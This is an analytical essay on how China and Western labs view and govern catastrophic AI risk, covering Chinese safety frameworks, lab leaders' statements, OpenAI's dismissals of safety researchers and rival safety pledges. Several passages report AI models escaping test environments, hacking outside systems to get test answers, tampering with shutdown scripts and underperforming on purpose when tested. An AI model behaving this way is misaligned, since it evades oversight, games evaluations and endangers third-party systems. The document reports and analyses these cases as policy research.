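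His ministry had addressed that danger a month earlier, in a public notice about an incident at OpenAI. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to its test. 光明网's *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (2026), a state television report republished by a national newspaper's website, describes the escape in detail and gives the ministry's advice that citizens avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, rely on official announcements for news about policy and public safety, and keep state secrets out of chatbots. It also emphasises that investigators turned to a Chinese open model after American ones proved unhelpful. This short text about *anquan* therefore covers loss of control together with rumour control, secrecy and national pride.

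### How the official texts changed

In two years, TC260 went from treating loss of control as a future possibility to describing reported cases of models evading control. It published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024, with the stated aim of promoting consensus among governments, companies and international organisations. The committee wrote that it could not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

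In Version 2.0, released in September 2025, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, and it made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of its governance principles. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies several other changes. The committee warned that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to exclude sensitive data on those subjects from training. It also proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Finally, it added warnings that a flaw in an open-weight model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could retrain such models for their own purposes.

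A week after version 2.0, TC260 issued more practical guidelines for classifying and responding to AI emergencies, but these did not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, was more cautious. In a November 2025 report, it proposed ranking risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It gave loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, "medium-low priority" because it rated the severity as very high but the near-term likelihood and the maturity of the technology as low. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots ranked slightly higher, at medium, because they are likely, though much less severe. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical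 preparation for loss of control.

This ranking is weaker evidence about belief than it seems. "Low near-term likelihood" is compatible with the 5% or 10% chance of extinction that researchers gave in the AI Impacts survey, since most of them answered a question with no deadline. The ranking also does not follow from expected harm. Suppose a data leak is certain and does one unit of harm, while a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance and does a million. The catastrophe's expected harm is then 1,000 units, so it should come first. CAICT reached a different order partly because it counted immature technology as a reason to wait. Someone who fears the eventual outcome could share that judgement about when to act.

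CAICT's testing is another indication of its priorities. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". But Ding found in ChinAI that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, false statements that models produce.

By September 2026 officials had real incidents to point to. At a press conference on the first of the month, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the regulator's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five *anquan* challenges, which appear in 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a state television report for a Chinese audience. Under the second, she described models that escaped their test environments and attacked real systems, and said that the risk of "extreme loss of control" called for a high degree of vigilance. The others were:

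- the unreliability and opacity of AI algorithms;
- AI agents with too much access to users' computers;
- misuse, including illegal content, biological research that crosses ethical lines, and lost jobs;
- "technological hegemony", by which she meant export controls, false test reports meant to smear other countries' models, and the spread of foreign values through training data.

Concordia AI headlined its brief on the subject "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". The headline is accurate, but it mentions only the risks on the regulator's list that most resemble Western worries. A headline about foreign values and export controls would have been just as accurate and given readers a very different idea of the regulator's fears.

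TC260 released Framework 3.0 two weeks later, on 14 September. Citing industry reports, the committee describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, or broke into outside systems to improve their scores. In the preface, it notes signs of recursive self-improvement and asks whether the speed and direction of AI development will exceed human prediction and control. In another chapter, it calls for work on shared guidelines for AI's catastrophic risks and describes innovation as the "first priority" (第一要务).

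The television report that 央广网 republished as *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) covered little of this. Experts there discussed contaminated training data, hidden back doors in open-source components, and checks by companies, third parties and regulators, but the word *shikong* does not appear. In another state television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said the new version puts more emphasis on agents because what they do online can now have physical consequences. He added that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it to assess companies.

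### The dispute over sincerity

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, think documents like these reflect real and growing concern. They argue largely that the intended audience is domestic. The government released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event the week before the UN General Assembly, which would have been a good place to launch it if it were mainly diplomacy. At the UN, the government presented a vague plan for international cooperation. The first framework had also led to action at home. Within four months TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

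They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who explained version 2.0 to Chinese readers. Hong considered its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes and wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". His account is better evidence than a diplomat's would be, because he was writing in Chinese for people who might have to apply the document.

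In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, disputed an earlier version of this view. Singer had cited a pledge by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with American developers about safeguards. Colville replied that the companies' promise to "red-team" their models, or probe them with difficult questions, probably meant something else. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to a CAC standard that was already being prepared at the time of the pledge. The standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and violations of "core socialist values" come first on its list of 31 risks. Sample questions tested whether a model treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

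Colville then asked three Chinese models an innocuous question in English, whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. The test was tiny, but it illustrates that labs put the political meaning of *anquan* into practice. CAICT, which is inside the Chinese system, likewise acknowledged in its report that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks.

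Later in 2025, Sheehan and Singer conceded that control of politically sensitive content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, that this was unlikely to change, and that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk. But they saw the new attention to weapons and loss of control as an attempt to prepare for large-scale dangers, and thought officials might be "giving real weight" to rhetoric that had mostly been symbolic. Colville thought scientists and policymakers in both countries were right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risk.

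The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about their importance. Colville shows that content control comes first among companies' obligations, but this doesn't rule out sincere concern about catastrophe. A ruling party that wants to control information has its own reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer similarly describe the fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control.

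Colville's claim that the Party's goals seriously constrain scientists is less well supported. He notes that two scientists who wrote a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the CAC standard. This shows that they took part in the state's work on content control, but he offers no direct evidence that they felt pressure to do so or had to keep quiet about other dangers.

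The events of 2026 have strengthened the Carnegie view in one respect, because the president and the regulator now warn about loss of control in their statements. Those events also gave officials a new motive. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Chinese policymakers had concentrated on immediate risks such as deepfakes and child safety until the hacking ability of the best models drew their attention to national security. Those models were mostly American, and ChinaTalk's *china on the hugging face incident* describes how some Chinese commentators presented the Hugging Face break-in as another case of dangerous American AI. But a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a British testing environment in August, and TC260 criticised both closed models and the open-weight models that Chinese labs favour in Framework 3.0.

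### English has the same problem

"AI safety" in English is hardly more precise. In the AI Safety Index, it covers both harm to children and preparation for loss of control. Other writers use it to mean preventing bias or stopping hackers. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) uses "safety" in its headline, but its first line refers to "AI security" and the article is mostly about cyber threats. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. A Chinese translator could use *anquan* for both names, in which case Chinese readers might not notice the change.

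American speakers have interests too. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that leading labs must slow the pace at which they improve their models. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, a policy that would hold back his Chinese competitors. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). In a longer article, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Global Times reporters argued that American companies wanted to preserve their market dominance, and pointed out that these companies were still racing to build new models and preparing to sell shares.

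A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman also responded on 14 September, saying that stoking fear harmed global AI governance, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). On the same day, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which contained its own warnings about recursive self-improvement and loss of control. The government could consistently hold that the danger was real and that Amodei was exploiting it. But a reader who saw only one of the two statements would badly misunderstand the official Chinese view.

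That combination of beliefs has support in the Chinese press. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, an opinion article for the business news outlet Yicai, found it very odd that American companies kept advancing their models while warning about them. He did not think this proved that they were spreading panic deliberately, but suspected that their talk of safety might also help them compete. He still wanted governments to take the danger seriously, and criticised people who dismissed every warning as hype. His examples were President Trump, who rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and said the risks were exaggerated, and the presidential adviser David Sacks, who called such warnings doom-mongering.

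Leaders' speeches in September 2026 made China look more worried about AI than the United States, but such speeches don't measure national belief. Trump wanted to keep America's lead, so he had as much reason to play the danger down as Xi had to present China as a responsible power.

### What public statements reveal about private belief

How much a statement reveals depends on whether the speaker would have made it anyway. In Bayesian terms, the odds that a speaker is privately worried should change by the ratio

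P(statement | worried) ÷ P(statement | not worried).

To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese official is worried about AI risk. After Xi's speech, perhaps 95% of worried officials who discuss AI would repeat that it must remain under human control, and so would 90% of the others. Hearing the phrase then raises the probability of worry only to about 51%. If 30% of worried legal scholars would publish a proposal to let the government halt AI development, but only 5% of other legal scholars would, reading one raises the probability that its author is worried from 50% to about 86%. Zhou Hui's essay may therefore be better evidence of its author's views than a president's speech is of the president's, and a growing number of similar official statements is weak evidence that more people are worried.

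Silence about a risk is also ambiguous evidence of belief. The television experts who discussed Framework 3.0 without mentioning loss of control may not have believed in that risk, or they may have thought viewers needed practical advice. An official who finds the danger plausible may avoid the subject because the leadership has made AI development a priority.

Official documents are also hard to interpret because they have many authors. Specialists from universities, research labs and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to Framework 2.0, and a sentence could have stayed in because a few people cared about it and nobody else objected. Institutions also have their own reasons to publish. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the annual updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy.

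The public texts show that catastrophic risk is a permissible subject in China, that senior officials know the main arguments, and that specialists have thought about countermeasures in some detail. A complete lack of awareness of the danger in China therefore cannot explain the low safety scores of Chinese labs. But none of the texts contains a probability, so they cannot show whether Chinese researchers would answer 1% or 10% in a survey.

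## What lab leaders and staff believe, and who decides

Researchers' beliefs can affect what a lab does if the people who run it share them, or if staff can get managers to act on them. A national survey doesn't show whether either is true. The heads of American labs disagree sharply about catastrophic risk, and some labs attract staff who already share their founders' views.

### What the leaders have said

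Most of the statements below come from the Future of Life Institute, which collects lab leaders' public statements because it grades companies partly on how openly they discuss extreme risks. Its collection ends in June 2026. Sam Altman's July statement comes from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and Mark Zuckerberg's comes from *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

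| Person | Lab | Country | Statement | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | US | Roughly a 25% chance of catastrophic outcomes | 2026 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | US | AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" | 2015 |
| | | | Living through runaway AI progress will feel "impressive but manageable" | 2025 |
| | | | Has discussed the "need" to slow AI development | July 2026 |
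| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | UK (US-owned) | It is unclear "how controllable" superintelligence will be | 2025 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | US | Deception by AI belongs among "longer-term theoretical risks" | 2024 |
| | | | Preaching AI doom and centralising regulation is itself more dangerous | July 2026 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | US | A 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad" | October 2024 |
| | | | AI "could kill us all" | 2026 |
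| Arthur Mensch | Mistral | France | Warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics" | February 2026 |
| Zhang Peng | Z.ai | China | Signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely | October 2025 |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | China | No statement on extreme risks | To June 2026 |
| Leaders of Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Cloud | China | Rarely discuss the subject; no statement recorded | To June 2026 |

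Only Amodei and Musk gave figures. Both figures are well above the 5% median for researchers educated in North America, but they aren't directly comparable with it because neither man was answering the question AI Impacts asked. For example, AI could "go bad" without killing anyone.

Altman's statements about AI risk have varied over time. In 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 he wrote on his blog that society is resilient and adapts quickly. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, and according to Huxiu he called it the first safety incident he had felt physically. If the incident changed his mind, a failure of safety practice at his own lab changed his belief, whereas the causal claim requires beliefs to influence practice.

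Liang's silence is hard to interpret. He rarely speaks in public about anything, and the Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. One of his researchers, Chen Deli, spoke at a state-backed conference later that year. Chen was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, mainly because he expected it to take over all human work, which is a serious concern but a different one from catastrophic risk.

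### Disagreement within countries and companies

Some American lab leaders hold views far from the North American median. Musk told jurors in a 2026 trial that AI might kill everyone. Zuckerberg has said that his company concentrates on the risks it can already see, though he thinks it makes sense to worry about biological weapons.

Mensch is even further from European researchers, whose median was also 5%. He told Le Monde in 2026 that the biggest near-term risk was AI's influence on how people think and vote. He has also accused large companies of using exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those competitors, so he has a commercial reason to hold and state this view.

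In China, Zhang signed a call for a prohibition, a stronger position than any American leader in the table expressed, while his counterparts at DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud said almost nothing on the subject. This is too little evidence to tell whether Chinese leaders agree with one another. It is also impossible to compare their views with those of Chinese researchers, whose views on extinction are unknown too.

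Leaders of the same company can disagree too. Hassabis has compared the risks of AI to climate change, but Sundar Pichai, who outranks him as chief executive of Google, told a 2025 summit in Paris that "The biggest risk could be missing out." At Meta, chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed a petition for tools to slow AI development, and Zuckerberg publicly attacked it.

The assumption that the people in charge of a lab share the beliefs of their country's researchers is therefore wrong for Mistral and at least some American labs, and untested for Chinese labs.

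### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish long prospectuses. These are useful evidence of what the companies' leaders believe because misleading statements in them are illegal, but they are meant to describe risks to shareholders rather than to humanity.

ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* calls Z.ai's prospectus surprisingly ideological. The company told investors that large language models develop through five stages, the last two being self-perception and consciousness. It said it could not guarantee reaching those two, so the risk it disclosed in that passage was that advanced AI might not arrive. The company also presented itself as the only major Chinese developer that cares deeply about safety in the international sense, and it was the only one to sign the Seoul commitments in 2024.

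Zhang had signed the call for a prohibition on superintelligence three months before the listing. A company does not contradict itself if it supports a ban that binds everyone but keeps building until one is in place. But a reputation for safety may help Z.ai sell its models abroad, so his signature is weaker evidence of private worry than it would be from a leader with nothing to gain.

MiniMax defined its goal as AI that can perform "the full range of human intellectual tasks". Its most popular product is a companion app, Talkie, with about 20 million monthly users, and the company looked forward to a time when everyone has an AI companion that truly knows them. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax somewhat acknowledged the legal risks if people misuse such companions, but was otherwise optimistic. The prospectus contains little evidence that MiniMax's managers were preoccupied with catastrophe,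 or that they had ruled it out.

### How staff choose labs and labs choose staff

Lab employees made their views public on 28 July 2026 in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition that Zuckerberg criticised. The signatories saw a "real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later.

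The main employers of first-day signatories were Anthropic (533), OpenAI (330), Google (191) and Meta (62), according to an unofficial copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Google is many times larger than Anthropic, so a far higher share of Anthropic's staff must have signed. All four companies are American-owned and draw their staff from the same national pool of researchers.

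Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition from their official accounts, so their employees risked little by signing and may have felt pressure to do so. At Meta, signing meant disagreeing with the chief executive, although some people may have signed before they knew his position. Each of the 62 signatures from Meta is therefore better evidence of conviction than each of the 533 from Anthropic. The petition can't be used to compare countries, because few employees of a Chinese lab would sign a request to the US government.

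People who worry about AI also choose employers partly because of that worry. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, citing concerns about OpenAI's governance, according to ABC15. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024, complaining publicly that safety had lost out to products. He then joined Anthropic and signed the petition as an employee there. Fortune (2024) described an exodus of safety researchers from OpenAI that year. Each move from one lab to another raises the average level of worry among staff at the new lab and lowers it at the old one, without changing the national average.

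A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Let *q* be the share of a country's researchers who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and suppose they are *k* times as likely as other researchers to join a particular lab. Their share of that lab's staff is then

*kq* ÷ (*kq* + 1 − *q*).

The earlier rough estimate for researchers educated outside Asia put *q*, the share who are worried, at 44%. If worried researchers were three times as likely as others to join a lab, 70% of its staff would be worried. If they were a third as likely to join, 21% would be. These values of *k* are invented, but the resulting gap of about 50 points between two labs in one country is far larger than the six points that may separate Asian-educated researchers from everyone else.

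Sorting may work differently in China. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host described the San Francisco Bay Area as a dense cluster of people who have known each other for years and read the same authors on AI risk. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, replied that Chinese developers are spread over several cities, and that the technology and policy worlds there are closely intertwined. He thought this might make views on policy more uniform across the Chinese hubs. If he is right, officials' views may predict what Chinese lab leaders say better than researchers' views do. Z.ai's customer base also supports this inference. In the first nine months of 2025, public-sector clients, including telecommunications companies, supplied about 43% of its revenue from models installed on customers' own computers.

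### Who can delay a release

An employee's worry affects a release only if someone with the power to hold back the model agrees, and the rules for that decision can matter as much as anyone's beliefs. For example, if five people, including the chief executive, review a release and each has an independent 30% chance of wanting to delay it, the chance of a delay depends on the rule. It is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if any one of them can stop the release, 30% if only the chief executive decides, and 16% if a majority must agree.

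OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute has urged the company to remove that power. The Safety and Security Committee sits above the advisory group. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman set up this committee to make recommendations, with himself in charge, weeks after he had dissolved an earlier safety team. Later in 2024, OpenAI turned it into a board committee that did not include him and gave it the authority to delay a release.

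The people who supply these bodies with evidence also matter. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said that senior researchers on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI agreed that these specialists now worked in other teams. This could bring them closer to the people who build the models but make it harder for them to object together.

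Outsiders know less about the other labs. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' consent. It found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions. None of the three Chinese companies has published a full account of who decides, so readers of Zhang's statement on superintelligence can't tell whether he could delay a Z.ai model if his board objected, or whether an official could delay one if he objected.

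People with formal authority may also be unable to make their decisions last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors opposed the decision, almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders can see little of the disagreements between a lab's staff and its management. One example is OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

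OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*), but it did not disclose what each person had done.

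The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on social media:

- Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing the rules for such an investigation as it went along.
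- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruitment and had asked for its removal, but the IT department had not acted. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad intent. He said that senior managers knew of this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

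They also denied leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to the press. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence they would need. A company that shares secrets with outside auditors needs rules for doing so, and employees can break such rules in good faith, especially when the rules are new. But the researchers' account is specific enough for OpenAI to rebut in detail if it is wrong.

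Wang, Jain and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so disagreement over whether AI is dangerous doesn't explain the dispute well. Korbak and colleagues quoted Pachocki's warnings about unreadable reasoning to support their own position. People who agreed about the danger could still disagree about how much to tell outsiders, and the company, as the employer, settled that disagreement.

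The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, whatever OpenAI's motives. Korbak and colleagues reported that their former coworkers were now afraid to speak, and asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Some of those coworkers may have remembered OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, a case reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had previously received an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

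The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Staff there may be content, or they may have no safe way to complain, so public disputes are poor evidence that one lab treats its worried employees worse than another does.

### From attitudes to acts

People's stated attitudes can differ greatly from what they do. For a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, campsites and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

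One flaw in the study is that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the reception desk. Some of the gap between words and deeds may therefore reflect differences between two people rather than one person's inconsistency. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, because the respondents seldom decide when a lab releases a model.

Later studies measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people and found a closer connection. In a 1995 meta-analysis, the psychologist Stephen Kraus pooled 88 of them and found an average correlation of 0.38, which means that attitudes accounted for about 14% of the variation in behaviour (0.38 squared). Attitudes therefore help predict behaviour, but most of the variation has other causes.

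The connection between national opinion and a lab's conduct should be weaker still, because it also depends on how closely lab leaders share researchers' beliefs. Suppose researchers' beliefs correlate at 0.5 with those of their country's lab leaders, which is generous given the table above, and leaders' beliefs correlate at 0.38 with what their labs do. If national opinion affects labs only through their leaders, it correlates with lab conduct at 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.19 and accounts for about 4% of the variation. Even 0.38 may be too high, because psychologists mostly study acts that one person can decide alone, and no single person decides everything a lab does.

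Attitudes predict behaviour much better when they concern the act itself. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that an attitude and an act should match in four respects: what is done, to what, in what setting and when. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard asked women about their attitudes to contraception and checked two years later whether they had used the pill. Use of the pill had a correlation of only 0.08 with attitudes to birth control in general, 0.32 with attitudes to the pill, and 0.57 with attitudes to using the pill in the next two years.

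One reason is that many other considerations come between a general attitude and a particular act. A woman may approve of birth control and still avoid the pill because she wants a child or dislikes the side effects. Her answer to a question about using the pill herself in the next two years would reflect those reasons. Similarly, a lab manager may put the risk of extinction at 10% but think that a particular model is too weak to be dangerous, or that a delay would only help a competitor. Zuckerberg's remarks suggest that he would be more willing to pay for tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon than for tests of whether it deceives people. A single probability of catastrophe would not show that difference. A better question for managers would be whether they would postpone their next release by a month if its biological tests were unfinished.

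## What Chinese and Western labs have promised, and what they have kept

A promise to hold back a dangerous model concerns a specific act, so it should predict a lab's conduct better than its leaders' general views on extinction do. Labs have made four main sets of safety promises since 2024: the Seoul commitments, a Chinese pledge, a revised version of that pledge, and the Paris Call of November 2026. The Chinese companies promised much less about catastrophic risk than the Seoul signatories did. But a French lab broke the Seoul commitments as plainly as a Chinese lab did, and four American-owned labs have since weakened their most demanding promise.

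### The Seoul commitments and the first Chinese pledge

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 with 16 signatories. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI), two were South Korean (Naver and Samsung) and two were from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute). Canada (Cohere), France (Mistral) and China (Zhipu, now Z.ai) had one each. The British government had added more organisations to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) by 7 February 2025.

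The text that the UK and Republic of Korea governments published has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies promised, among other things, to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds;
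- publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025;
- tell the public how they were carrying all this out, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Only the framework had a deadline. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the companies' low turnout did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

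Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, runs the alliance. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, MiniMax, Tencent, Zhipu, ByteDance's cloud business and two state telecommunications companies. Moonshot did not sign. Zhipu was the only company among the first signatories of both texts.

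The Chinese companies promised, without setting dates, to appoint a safety leader and a specialist team, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research frontier safety.

### The two texts compared

| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | By staff and outsiders, for "severe and novel threats" | By specialist teams before each release or update; for large models, priority to general reasoning and to uses such as healthcare, finance and law |
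| Thresholds for severe risk | Levels of risk that would be intolerable, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no definition |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | Nothing |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, then public information on how the company applies it | Safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and potential risks; no framework and no date |

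The Chinese signatories' promise on red-teaming doesn't mention severe threats, which fits Colville's view that they meant tests for banned content. The Carnegie Endowment sees strong similarities between the two texts, but it overstates them when it describes both as promising red-teaming to identify severe threats.

A company that never checked whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon could still keep all six Chinese promises, but it would breach the Seoul commitments. To keep the Chinese promises, it might test a medical chatbot for wrong diagnoses, encrypt its users' data, appoint a head of safety and publish a list of the chatbot's limitations.

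The Seoul text omits the poisoning of training data, which the Chinese signatories promised to detect, and contains nothing specific about open-weight models. The Chinese companies promised "appropriate safety measures" for open-source releases but didn't say what these would be. Each Seoul signatory chooses its own thresholds, so a company could comply by setting them so high that no model would ever reach them. Neither text provides for an inspector or a penalty.

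Neither text mentions extinction or loss of control. The closest either comes is a Chinese promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, listed alongside bias and discrimination.

### The Chinese reissue of 2025

In February 2025, during the Paris summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, describes it as a coalition rather than a new government agency. Its Chinese name means "network", and its members include Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and Tsinghua University, which provides its address and many of its leading staff. Its public face is Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and its other leaders include Andrew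 Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and Zeng Yi.

CnAISDA brings together many of the Chinese experts who have warned publicly about advanced AI. Its founders called for thresholds that would give early warning of systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In June 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its creation a pivotal moment for Chinese AI governance, while warning of substantial domestic challenges. An official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed in July that CnAISDA had government support. But in autumn 2025 it had no budget, no dedicated staff and no Chinese-language website, and it worked mainly on relations with foreign experts.

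CnAISDA presented a revised version of the companies' pledge at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the first five promises were unchanged. In the sixth, the companies now promised to assess the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but the text no longer mentioned agents, robots or "uncontrollable elements". A new seventh promise covered international cooperation.

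The revision contained no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to stop, although CnAISDA's founders had asked for such thresholds five months earlier. Chinese experts' concern had evidently not led to obligations for Chinese companies.

Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek signed the 2025 version. Elmgren, Singer and Guest found it "conspicuously absent". AI Safety in China reported that Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE had joined the original 17 signatories, which would put DeepSeek on the new list, and the Future of Life Institute also lists DeepSeek under the 2025 text. One possible explanation is that CAICT's website combined the signatories of both versions, in which case DeepSeek's name on such a list would show only that it had signed in 2024.

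The website also summarised 43 ways companies were carrying out the pledge, but AI Safety in China found the summaries too generic to show what any one company did.

### The Paris Call

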